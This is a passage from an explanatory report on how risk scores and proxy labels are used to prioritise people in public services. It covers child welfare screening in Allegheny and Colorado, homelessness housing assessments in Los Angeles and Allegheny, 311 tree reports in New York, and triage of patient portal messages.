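The paper's estimate of "unwarranted" disparity has the same weakness. It compares Black and White families with equal potential for future maltreatment, but measures that potential by foster placement within six months. On this measure, the gap in investigations fell from about 9–10 points to 6–7.

The third row of the table is better evidence, because it does not use removal and the investigators who confirm allegations don't see the score. Unconfirmed investigations fell by 18% in both groups but rose among the reports that the county must investigate. However, the agency itself still judges whether an allegation is confirmed.

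The reductions in the investigation and removal gaps do not depend on how well removal measures harm, because they count what happened to families. Neither does the paper's finding that, among 29 screeners who worked both before and after the launch, the racial gap in investigations came to vary much less from one screener to another. Determining whether children were safer as a result requires a record of harm.

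### When a family keeps its children

Two evaluations that Allegheny County commissioned from Stanford University rely on other agency decisions. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) examined Version 1 of the tool. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summary, they compared about 31,000 children from before the launch with about 34,000 from after it. They treated an investigation as well chosen if the investigator opened a case for services, or if someone reported the child again within two months.

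The share of well-chosen investigations rose, though the effect weakened over time, especially for Black children. This measure relies on repeat reports, which is awkward because the developers dropped re-referral from the model partly because it was a poor sign of danger. The county warns in its summary that if the public reports Black families too readily, a correct decision to dismiss can look wrong when somebody calls again. Children whose reports were dismissed were no less likely than before to be reported again, and those aged 4 to 6 were slightly more likely, probably because of the change to home visits.

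Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared reports from before the county had any tool with reports from late October 2019 onwards, when a later version of the tool was in use. The county investigated more high-risk children, but the share of investigated children it accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. The rate of removal within 180 days fell by 2.7 points for reports the county chose to investigate and by 1.5 points for reports it had to investigate. The evaluators caution that they can't fully separate the tool's effects from those of policy changes and the pandemic.

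They treat the fall in removals as a success, reasoning that a timely investigation can bring help that makes removal unnecessary. Rittenhouse and colleagues count an investigation without a removal in the next six months as a false positive. So a family that is investigated and keeps its children counts as a success in one study and a mistake in the other. Rittenhouse and colleagues recognize that this makes their measure hard to interpret, so they added the one based on confirmed allegations. Removal records can't show which interpretation is right because they don't show whether the child was in danger when the investigator arrived.

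### A trial that counted hospital admissions

The best evidence that such scores can protect children comes from *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills's report on a randomized trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial used a model similar to Allegheny's, built by the same developers. The model predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, mostly from the family's past contact with the agency, and does not use the new allegation.

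The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The teams could see the children's scores for about half of the households, chosen at random, and each household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

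Children in households with visible scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the agency removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than children it did not remove. The agency does not decide who is admitted to hospital, so these results avoid the circularity of the Allegheny error rates.

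These results are open to some doubt. The researchers specified the six outcomes in advance but not the index that combines them, and its p-value is only just below the usual threshold. Severe neglect can also go unrecorded, because a hospital visit requires an adult to take the child there. The tool's developers supplied the scores and the random assignments, and they lead the research programme that the trial belongs to. Black children made up only about 4% of the sample, too few to show whether the tool changed harm among them. The tool did lead teams to investigate fewer Black children with low scores.

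The teams investigated the same share of children as before, and no more of those with high scores, but they shifted investigations from healthier children towards those whose hospital records showed signs of harm. The gains came mainly from complicated cases. Notes from the teams' meetings suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, and that they spent more of the discussion on the current allegation and on what had changed at home.

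The trial therefore supports giving workers a summary of a family's records, but it does not show that predicted removal ranks families correctly. Grimon and Mills estimate that investigating strictly by score would have been worse than the teams' decisions, both at finding harmed children and at treating groups equally. That estimate is less certain than the main result because the law did not allow a trial arm in which the algorithm decided alone.

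Injuries also fell in a study of the effect of investigation itself. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025), in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, compared children just above and just below the score at which an investigation becomes the default. These children should be nearly alike apart from the default. Those just above the line had fewer injuries in the next two months. They also received more preventive care, so the drop in injuries is less likely to reflect parents avoiding doctors. The researchers attribute the benefit to the investigation rather than to removal. They also found that investigations made a parent more likely to go to jail. The study is good evidence that investigating helps children near the threshold, but it can't show whether children with much lower scores would have gained as much or more.

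### Scores in the hands of people who decide the outcome

Allegheny hides the score from investigators, but other agencies have used scores at later stages. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

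The drop in later reports is encouraging, and most such reports come from people outside the agency. But the placements themselves could explain part of the drop, because a child in foster care is away from the home that prompted the first report. In the trial, placements rose among the children with the highest scores, so retraining a model on those placements could start a self-fulfilling loop.

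*Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024), which uses data from 121 counties in eight states, has a similar problem. After counties adopted risk models for use during investigations, confirmations of maltreatment among investigated children fell by around 1%, mostly among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. This may mean that workers stopped confirming weak allegations or that low scores led them to overlook some maltreatment, and a count of confirmations can't distinguish the two.

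### What workers did with the scores

Allegheny's screeners often did not follow the tool's scores. From December 2016 to November 2018, they investigated 61% of the referrals that Version 1 scored in the mandatory-investigation range and 31% of those it rated low, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summary.

Some of this disagreement was well founded. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the launch, but that screeners were less likely to follow a score when the technical fault had made it wrong. A screener who had read a long history of neglect reports could see that a very low score made no sense.

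Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of Allegheny decisions and interviewed the screeners. The Black-White difference in investigation rates was 9%, but would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The screeners said they weighed each case as a whole and made allowances for the tool's limits. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. Their own finding that the tool narrowed the gap is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result, because they compared screeners who had the tool with screeners who lacked it, while Cheng and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with the tool on its own. Together, the results suggest that screeners and the tool produced a smaller gap than either would have alone.

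The most direct evidence on such decisions comes from Douglas County, Colorado, where teams let researchers film their meetings. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts covering 207 referrals, some of which went to teams with access to a removal score. The teams discussed each case before looking at the score. If it matched their view, they moved on. They mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range; one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score conflicted with their view, they usually explained why they thought it was wrong and kept their decision.

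A score changed the outcome in only two cases. In one, the team had decided to dismiss a report of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16, they went back over the child's unexplained cuts. In the other, the team had planned to dismiss a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation. Across the sample, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions. The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers would study the recordings.

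Workers objected that the model gave too much weight to the past and to particular factors such as alcohol, and that it did not account for the present situation. In one case, a child had been hurt in an altercation with their mother. A worker remarked that without the family's earlier record the score "would be a 1", since the model didn't use the new report. That criticism was correct, but others were guesses. For example, workers assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, although this model did not use criminal records. All three objections concern the model's inputs and how it weighs them, rather than the difference between removal and harm. Some workers admitted that they did not understand what the scores meant.

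When agencies offer the score only as information, its influence can also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States whose software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk referrals but had no such effect on higher-risk ones. The overall effect shrank over time. In Allegheny, by contrast, the lasting change was at high scores, where investigation is the default.

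### What human review can correct

A screener can catch an error that is visible in a single case. The faulty Allegheny scores conflicted with records that screeners had in front of them, and the Douglas County workers knew about an injury that the model did not account for. This safeguard is stronger than the one in the hospital programme because somebody reads every child welfare report, whereas doctors were asked to consider only patients whose scores had already passed a threshold.

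Label bias is much harder to see from one case. Suppose judges remove children from families with long public records at lower levels of danger than they require for other families. A score of 17 would then mean less danger for a family with a long record than for one without, but each score would look reasonable beside its own file. To notice the difference, a screener would have to compare what happened to many children from both kinds of family. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that Allegheny's screeners do not normally learn what became of the families they referred or dismissed, so they can't make this comparison. If the county did send them outcomes, removals would be the easiest to send, and screeners would learn to predict removal, the proxy label, more accurately.

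Human review is also least likely to catch a bias in the label when the reviewers share it. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a worker question a score that matched the team's own view. If caseworkers and courts are both too suspicious of a certain kind of family, a model trained to predict removals will score those families too high, and screeners will take the high scores as independent confirmation.

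Overrides also depend partly on who takes the call. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely to open an investigation, even after accounting for the score and other features of the case.

Agencies can make workers follow a score more closely by attaching a default to it. In Allegheny, a screener who doubts a high score needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report, which is probably why the tool's effect on high-scoring reports lasted. But a default also gives the label more influence over screeners' decisions, and Allegheny's does not catch errors caused by low scores, because a screener misled by one has no reason to ask for a second opinion.

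## Housing and city services: ranking by self-report, past service use and complaints

Housing offices and city repair crews work largely from requests, whereas most families reported to a child protection hotline never asked for its attention. People in need, or their neighbours, therefore supply some of the information used to decide who goes first. This can favour streets where residents complain promptly and people who are willing to describe their problems.

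### Scoring people by their own answers

In American cities, far more homeless people qualify for supported housing than there are places available. Since 2012, the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required the local homelessness systems it funds to assess applicants in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first. Until recently, the most widely used assessment was the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a questionnaire from the consultancy OrgCode and the organization Community Solutions. OrgCode wanted it to replace allocating housing by luck, order of arrival or as a reward for good behaviour.

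The VI-SPDAT is a simple rule that involves no training. Applicants answer 34 mostly yes-or-no questions about their housing history, personal risks, daily functioning and health, according to *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020). Each adverse answer adds one point, as *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) explains, and the total runs from 0 to 17. The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023) describes how agencies in Los Angeles used that total to decide whom to offer permanent housing.

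The intended target is vulnerability, but the proxy label is the vulnerability a person admits to a case worker. The questions cover drug use, self-harm and debts, and someone who is afraid to answer yes will get a lower score. Interviewers in Los Angeles did not tell people that their answers produced a score, according to the Online Journalism Awards' page on *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing*, so applicants could not know that a cautious answer might lower it.

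The fullest test of the questionnaire is the CESTTRR team's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), a three-year study for local funders and the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA). The team linked 71,747 assessments made between 2015 and 2018 with county records for the following two years. It counted a person as vulnerable if the records showed at least one "adverse event": an emergency or inpatient visit to a county hospital, a mental health crisis admission, a jail booking or probation, a substance use diagnosis, or a death recorded by the medical examiner. The VI-SPDAT predicted these events with an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

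It also missed a larger share of vulnerable people in some groups than in others. For each person who later had an adverse event, the team subtracted the probability of such an event implied by the person's score from one. The average, a kind of miss rate, was 54% for White clients, 5.9 percentage points higher for Black clients and 3.2 points higher for Latino clients.

The team had nearly as much access as the researchers who audited the hospital algorithm, with scores and later records for the same people, but it had no direct measure comparable to a blood test. Every adverse event on the list except death requires contact with an institution, so a sick person who avoided hospitals and the police would count as not vulnerable. And if deputies arrest Black people more readily than White people, some of the racial gap reflects policing rather than a fault in the questionnaire. The team chose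 the list with an advisory board, most of whose members had been homeless, which is a good way to decide which harms matter but doesn't make them easier to observe.

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, VI-SPDAT scores also differed by race, averaging 7.5 for Black single adults and 8.4 for White ones (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*). This difference alone does not prove bias, because the White clients were somewhat more likely to have a disability or be chronically homeless.

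### What Los Angeles uses instead

OrgCode advised communities in December 2020 to phase out the VI-SPDAT, arguing that many had not administered it as intended and that debates over the questionnaire distracted from housing people. The CESTTRR team then built a replacement for single adults by reweighting the old questions to predict adverse events. An advisory board reworded the questions to make them clearer and less distressing. One case worker who tried the new version learned new things about two clients they had worked with for more than a year, which suggests that the old interview could miss a lot.

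The new questionnaire has 19 items. The statistical method had discarded about half of them, but community members asked to keep them. The questionnaire's AUC is 0.60. A version built only for accuracy reached 0.64, but the team accepted the lower AUC to bring the racial gaps in the miss rate below one percentage point.

The weights reflect the choice of outcome. Spending more than 24 hours in police detention in the past six months adds five points, more than any other item, while a recent hospital stay adds one. Jail bookings are among the adverse events, and past detention presumably predicts them well. A frail person who has never been arrested could therefore rank below a healthier person who has, even if both answer every question honestly.

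*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that LAHSA had stopped ranking people by VI-SPDAT score and was using the score as one factor in eligibility. A notice for *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* in April 2026 describes the LA HAT, a 19-item questionnaire, as the replacement for the VI-SPDAT for adults. Other places are writing their own tools, including Fresno and Madera counties in California (Central Valley Health Policy Institute, *Fresno Madera Continuum of Care Coordinated Entry System Matching Assessment Tool Development*, 2025).

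The institutions around the Los Angeles tool are changing too. On June 11, 2026, HUD announced that it would suspend all funding to LAHSA and the wider Los Angeles homelessness system. On July 1, the county took direct control of the homelessness programmes it funds, some of which LAHSA had administered (Los Angeles County Department of Homeless Services and Housing, *LA County Successfully Completes Transition of County-Funded Homeless Services Contracts*, 2026).

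### Predicting jail, hospital and shelter records

The CESTTRR team also trained a model on about 100 inputs, including people's past use of county services, and it predicted adverse events with an AUC of 0.83. This result is a strong argument for using records instead of interviews, though one would expect an agency's past records to predict its future ones.

Allegheny County replaced the VI-SPDAT interview with the Allegheny Housing Assessment in August 2020. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains in *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) that the interview was slow, could upset people in a crisis, and depended on their memory and willingness to discuss stigmatized behaviour. The order in which households were ranked mattered because about 800 places opened up in 2019, while more than 2,000 eligible households were assessed.

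The Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) scores people using linked records from the Allegheny County Data Warehouse, which the county's child welfare tool also uses. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) lists the four outcomes that the current version predicts, all within 12 months of the assessment. The table's third column gives the share of assessments in the training data that were followed by each outcome.

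| Outcome | What counts | Share | Weight in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health inpatient care | At least one inpatient service funded by Medicaid | 12.1% | 1/6 |
| Frequent emergency care | Four or more emergency room visits | 23.9% | 1/6 |
| Jail | At least one booking at Allegheny County Jail | 15.6% | 1/6 |
| Homelessness | Any shelter use or contact with street outreach | 31.6% | 1/2 |

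A separate model predicts each outcome and gives a score from 1 to 20. Software converts these scores to points, with a maximum of 15 for homelessness and 5 for each of the others. It then adds up the points and converts the total to a final score from 1 to 10. Someone with the highest score for homelessness and the lowest for everything else gets 15 points, as does someone with the lowest score for homelessness and the highest for jail, psychiatric care and emergency care. Treating these two people as equally in need is a value judgement, and it is built into the weights used for every applicant.

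Until 2025, the tool predicted only the first three outcomes. Its AUC for future homelessness was 0.54, so for about five years the county rationed housing with a score that barely predicted who would stay homeless. The old version predicted its three target outcomes reasonably well, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.73, so a test on those outcomes alone would have missed the problem. The update raised the AUC for homelessness to 0.68. The county justifies the change by citing evidence that housing programmes prevent further homelessness, and reasons that people at high risk of it are therefore the most likely to benefit.

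Housing may prevent the predicted events, so the county trained the models only on assessments that had not led to housing. This left out many of the people with the highest scores, so the county estimated everyone's chance of getting housing and gave more weight to people who had a high chance but did not get it. For example, if half of a group of similar applicants got housing, each of the others would count double.

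This corrects the ranking only if people who missed out resemble similar applicants who got a place, and some may not. Cheng and colleagues note that staff take people off the waiting list if they can't reach them for 45 days, unless those people are in a shelter or an outreach programme. People removed this way may be in more trouble than those who stay in touch, or may have found somewhere to live.

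### Harm that leaves no record

Suppose a woman sleeps in her car, avoids shelters and outreach workers, and has untreated severe depression. She may be in great danger, but none of the four outcomes will appear in her records unless something changes. A model trained on many people like her will rate them as low risk.

The county can see medical outcomes only for people on Medicaid, so it trained the two medical models on 13,673 of its 18,008 assessments. The jail outcome covers only the county's own jail. The tool does not predict domestic or sexual violence, though the county asks every caller about domestic violence and reserves some beds for survivors.

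Gaps of this kind may partly explain a shift in high scores from women to men. The homelessness outcome raised men's scores because 38% of men and 26% of women had a shelter stay or outreach contact in the following year. Women's share of the top score of 10 fell from 30% to 23% among single people. Among families with scores of 7 to 10, the share headed by women fell from 83% to 71%. Men may be at higher risk, but if women more often stay with acquaintances or hide from outreach workers, their homelessness is less likely to be recorded. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services concludes that the update does not substantially shift the allocation of resources, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of almost a quarter in single women's share of the top score.

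Deaths are a useful check because they usually leave a record whether or not the person sought help. Of the people the old version scored 8 to 10, 4.5% died, compared with 4.4% of those the updated version scored in that range. For homelessness, the share rose from 41% to 56%. The new outcome therefore made the tool much better at finding people who would use shelters or meet outreach workers, but no better at finding people who would die.

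Records can also change when need does not. Vaithianathan and Kithulgoda's *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020) warned that jail bookings and emergency visits had fallen during the pandemic, which would lower the model's inputs. The county updated the model in November 2020 to restore its performance.

### When the file is too thin

For people with little history in the county, staff use a short interview called the Alt-AHA. It applies to anyone who has fewer than 90 days of records, has recently arrived or is fleeing domestic violence. Its developers built it from the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted the first three AHA outcomes. The applicant's place in the queue then depends on the higher of the AHA and Alt-AHA scores. This is a sensible safeguard against missing records, but it brings back self-report for the people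 the county has the least data on.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services estimates that about 5% of cases lack enough data for an AHA score. Cheng and colleagues found that staff used the interview much more often than that, in 399 (18%) of 2,219 assessments of single adults after the launch, though some of those interviews were for reasons other than missing data. White clients were about twice as likely as Black clients to have the interview (24.5% against 11.8%), largely because the county had less data on White clients.

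Replacing the VI-SPDAT gave Black and White clients similar scores overall, but White clients were still more likely to enrol in a housing programme. Enrolment rose from 17.6% to 23.3% among White clients and from 14.5% to 19.5% among Black clients. There was no significant gap among clients whom staff assessed with AHA alone. Among those with an Alt-AHA interview, 30.0% of White clients and 15.4% of Black clients enrolled. This difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for eligibility factors such as chronic homelessness, though the sample was small.

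The two tools also prioritised largely different people. Cheng and colleagues calculated AHA scores for clients from before the launch and found a rank correlation of only 0.22 with their VI-SPDAT scores. At least one of the tools must therefore be a poor measure of need. The study is good evidence about who got help, but it followed people only as far as enrolment, so it can't show which tool is the poor measure and is weak evidence about whether the right people were helped. The launch also coincided with the pandemic, and one of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, had led the AHA's development.

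AHA was still in use in January 2026, now run by county staff, who fill each vacancy from the top of the list. A coordinator makes the final referral, and staff can discuss a case if the score seems wrong. Applicants can't opt out of AHA when the county has enough data on them. The county's documents are inconsistent about whether the models use race. The list of questions and answers says the model does not, but the methodology report from the same month includes race and ethnicity among the inputs the developers considered. The models kept between 25 and 29 of the 30 demographic inputs, so at least some of them probably use race or ethnicity.

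### Repairing what residents report

City repair crews face a similar shortage of information, since no city can inspect every street each day. Many American cities rely on residents to report potholes, fallen trees and broken hydrants through a phone line and app called 311. New York receives more than 3 million of these reports a year, which give the city cheap, current information about problems it would otherwise miss.

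Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied reports about street trees to New York's parks department, where Bhandaram worked. The department sends inspectors first to the more hazardous types of problem, and also gives priority to problems reported earlier or more often. It aims to rank problems by danger to the public, but complaints are part of the proxy it uses. A neighbourhood that reports quickly has two advantages, because its first report arrives sooner and further reports then move the problem up the list.

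To show that some neighbourhoods under-report, a researcher has to know how many problems there were. Ten reports from a district might mean that ten branches fell and residents reported them all, or that forty fell and residents reported a quarter of them. Liu and colleagues prove that a list of reported incidents alone can't distinguish these two cases. Their solution uses duplicate reports of the same incident, which the department links when it inspects.

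They assume that once a problem exists, people report it at random moments but at a steady average rate, λ reports a day. The average wait for the first report is then 1/λ days. Nobody knows when the branch fell, so that wait is invisible. But the first report proves that the problem exists, and any later reports should arrive at the same rate. The researchers therefore start a clock at the first report, leave that report out of the count, and stop the clock when the department inspects or begins work, or after 100 days at the latest. For incidents of one type, the estimate is:

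λ = later reports ÷ total days on the clock

In each of two invented districts, 50 hazardous trees are observed for a combined 500 days. The first district produces 100 later reports, so the reporting rate λ is 0.2 a day and the average wait for a first report is 5 days. The second produces 25, so λ is 0.05 a day and the average wait is 20 days. The same rates can be used to estimate how many problems go unreported. If a hazard disappears after 30 days without any action by the city, the chance that no one has reported it by then is e^(−30λ), or about 0.2% in the first district and 22% in the second.

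The end of the observation window must be chosen carefully, because if the window always closed just before the second report, the count would be zero however often people complained. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is valid if the end of the window depends on the reporting rate only through reports that have already arrived. Ending the window at an inspection can meet this condition, even if earlier complaints prompted the inspection.

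The researchers used a regression that lets λ vary with the type of problem, the tree's condition, an inspector's risk rating and the location. They also allowed for incidents that can receive only one report, such as personal requests for pruning, and estimated that these made up about two-thirds of the total. The final data covered 81,638 incidents from 2017 to 2020. The table shows some of the estimated average delays before the first report.

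| Problem with an average-sized tree | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, high risk rating | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, medium risk rating | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots, sewer or sidewalk, low risk rating | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Among smaller areas, some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others. Reporting was faster in denser and richer areas and in those with more White residents, but each link was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in the White share of the population was associated with a 5.8% higher reporting rate. An analysis of more than 900,000 reports in Chicago also found large differences between neighbourhoods, though some of the demographic patterns were different.

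### Checking an estimate without the true count

Liu and colleagues had no list of fallen branches, so their results depend much more on the model than those of the hospital audit, which could compare each score with the patient's illness. In the raw data, incidents in Manhattan had fewer reports each than those in Queens (1.12 against 1.31). Inspectors reached Manhattan sooner, typically after about two days compared with five or six, which left less time for duplicate reports. Manhattan's reporting rate is higher only after adjusting for time and the mix of incidents.

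Tropical Storm Isaias allowed a partial check of the predicted reporting delays. It hit New York around midday on August 4, 2020, so the researchers knew roughly when the damage reported over the next ten days had happened. When they grouped incidents by predicted delay, the group averages matched the true delays closely, with a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method can thus identify kinds of incident that residents report late, but it gives little information about how long a particular branch has been down.

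Liu and colleagues suggest that the department could rank incidents by their estimated start instead of the date of the first report, send more staff to slow-reporting neighbourhoods, or inspect those neighbourhoods without waiting for complaints. The evidence is stronger for the last two, which rely on averages. The department was considering all three, but the paper reports no results from any of them.

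Better reporting would not remove all the inequality. The city dealt with the most dangerous tree problems within about 2 days after they occurred in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens. Much of the difference came from delays in inspection and repair. Bronx residents reported such problems quickly but waited a long time for the work.

The estimates may also understate how long people take to report problems. An incident enters the data only if someone reports it and an inspector visits, which is more likely for branches on busy streets than for similar ones on quiet streets. The method does not suit problems inside homes, such as bed bugs, because it needs reports from people who notice the same problem independently, and there is usually no passer-by to report these if the tenant doesn't.

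## Messages and calls: when wording decides the order

A city that ranks repairs by complaints overlooks residents who don't complain. Everyone in a clinic's message queue has already asked for help, but their place in it can depend on how they asked.

Many American patients write to their doctors through a patient portal, a secure website run by the clinic or hospital. Each message usually goes to a pool that several staff share. As *Differences in Care Team Response to Patient Portal Messages by Patient Race* explains, a triage nurse answers it or forwards it to someone else, such as the doctor. Some health systems first run software that labels the messages or sorts them by urgency.

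The order of the inbox matters because doctors seldom change it. In *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*, Apathy, Hicks and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians and watched them work through their messages. Most first opened the items that colleagues had marked as high priority. Six did no other prioritizing, mainly because they had no time and had to deal with every message anyway. Apathy and colleagues also warn that sorting by topic is different from ranking by urgency. The topic "logistics" can cover both a request for an urgent appointment during a flare-up and a note from a patient who is running ten minutes late.

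### A heavy arm and a blister

Suppose two messages reach a clinic in the same minute. One reads, "left arm feels heavy since this morning and i keep dropping things. no rush". The other reads, "Dear Dr. Lee, I am in agony with this blister and it is an emergency!! I have been waiting since Monday, which is awful. Can you call me today?" The patient with the heavy arm may be having a stroke and should go to hospital at once, while the patient with the blister can probably wait.

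A keyword rule gives a message one point for each listed term it contains, such as "emergency", "agony", "stroke" or "chest pain". The blister message gets two points and the arm message gets none. The clinic could add "arm" and "heavy" to the list, but people describe a stroke in many ways, and a longer list would also give points to a message from someone whose arm aches after carrying heavy shopping.

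A sentiment score estimates how positive or negative the writing is. The simplest kind subtracts the number of negative words from the number of positive ones. "Agony", "emergency" and "awful" give the blister message a score of −3, while the arm message scores 0. If the clinic puts the most negative messages first, the blister message again comes before the arm message. A better sentiment model would not help, because the patient with the blister really is more upset. Sentiment may be a reasonable label for a customer-service team that wants to reach angry customers before they leave, but a clinic needs to know how urgently each patient needs care.

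A trained classifier learns its weights from past messages and their labels. Suppose the clinic's label records whether staff forwarded a message to the doctor. A logistic regression might then start every message at −2, add 1.5 for "emergency", 0.5 for a greeting by name, 0.5 for a double exclamation mark, 0.4 for "arm" and 0.3 for "heavy", and subtract 0.2 for "no rush". The totals are −1.5 for the arm message and 0.5 for the blister message, which convert to the probabilities in the table.

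| Method | Arm message | Blister message |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword points | 0 | 2 |
| Sentiment score (most negative goes first) | 0 | −3 |
| Classifier's probability of urgency | 18% | 62% |

The classifier's mistake comes from the label it was trained to predict. If doctors had read the same past messages and marked the ones that described dangerous symptoms, "arm", "heavy" and "dropping" would probably have received larger weights, and the same software might have put the message about the arm first.

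Even with good labels, triage software can miss hazards. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested keyword rules, trained classifiers and language models on 2,000 text messages from Medicaid patients in three states. Three physicians reviewed the messages without seeing the software's output and identified 165 that revealed a hazard. The keyword and pattern rules caught 10 of these.

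A logistic regression caught 160 but flagged 1,825 of the 2,000 messages, so staff would have had to read nearly all of them. The best AUC among the methods that produced a score was 0.61. Basu and colleagues trained their classifiers on physicians' labels, but for only 570 messages. The poor results seem to reflect weak prediction of a sensible target more than a failure of the label.

The language models had no training on these patients' messages. GPT-5.5 caught 53 hazards, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 49 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 3, though their developers have since released newer models. Claude caught 81.5% of the hazards in 41 scenarios that physicians wrote for comparison, but only 29.7% of those in the real messages. The patients wrote more simply and far more colloquially than the physicians, which may explain part of the drop. A hospital that tested a classifier only on scenarios written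 by its own doctors could easily overestimate how well it would work.

### Who hears back from their own doctor

Staff decisions are an easy source of labels because the messaging system already records who answered each message. Mitchell Tang and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2026, examined how those decisions relate to the way patients write. Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages may decide whether their physician ever sees* (2026) describes the study in detail. The study covers 3,619,390 message threads from 511,020 adults who wrote to primary care clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, between 2021 and 2023. People, mostly nurses and medical assistants, did the triage.

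Someone on the care team replied to 77.5% of the threads, and the clinician the patient had written to replied to 32.0%. The researchers then adjusted for patients' health, the clinician and practice, and the timing of the message. After that adjustment, the chance of getting any reply was 1.1 percentage points lower for Black patients than for White patients, and the chance of a reply from the clinician they had written to was 3.7 points lower.

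To look for the reason, Tang and colleagues analyzed about 990,000 threads in English. They used software to sort the messages into 20 topics and measure their style, including length, reading level, sentiment, punctuation, politeness and opening words. They then split each gap in replies into parts associated with content and with style. Calculations of this kind typically multiply the difference in how often two groups use a feature by that feature's association with replies. For instance, if one group greeted the doctor by name 10 percentage points less often, and a greeting went with a 13-point higher reply rate, greetings would account for 1.3 points of the gap.

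| Gap in replies from the intended clinician | Writing style accounts for | Content accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients | 48.0% | 5.7% |
| Hispanic and White patients | 34.9% | less than zero |
| High school and college education | 60.5% | 12.7% |
| Medicaid and commercial insurance | 42.8% | 10.1% |

By these shares, style accounts for about 1.8 points of the 3.7-point gap between Black and White patients, and content for about 0.2. The negative figure for Hispanic patients means that the topics they wrote about would, if anything, have got them more replies from their own clinician than White patients got.

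Clinicians replied to 38.7% of the messages that began with their last name and 25.7% of those with no greeting. Reply rates varied more with length. According to epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026), the intended clinician replied to 49.7% of messages longer than 200 words, but only 21.0% of those with 4 to 25 words. Messages with question marks, exclamation marks or positive sentiment also got more replies. Messages containing "please" got replies less often than others (26.8% against 33.8%), perhaps because people use the word in routine requests. The arm message has 14 words and no greeting, both of which went with fewer replies.

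Tang points out in Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Finds How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor* that nurses have to judge urgency and complexity quickly, so it is understandable if writing style influences them.

The study by Tang and colleagues can't prove that writing style caused the pattern it found. They argue that a hidden cause is less likely because the pattern held across topics and groups of patients. But 20 topics are a coarse measure of content. One patient may write about a slightly high blood pressure reading and another about a very high one with blurred vision, and both messages would count as "blood pressure". The more serious message would probably be longer because there is more to report, so the analysis would attribute some of the effect of severity to style. Greetings are harder to explain this way, although patients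 who address their doctor by name may also know that doctor better. A stronger test would present the same symptoms in different styles, as researchers have done with language models.

A reply from a nurse may also be quicker than one from the doctor and just as good. The 3.7-point gap therefore measures access to a particular doctor, and only indirectly whether staff ranked patients by need. The study also doesn't count phone or in-person replies that staff did not record.

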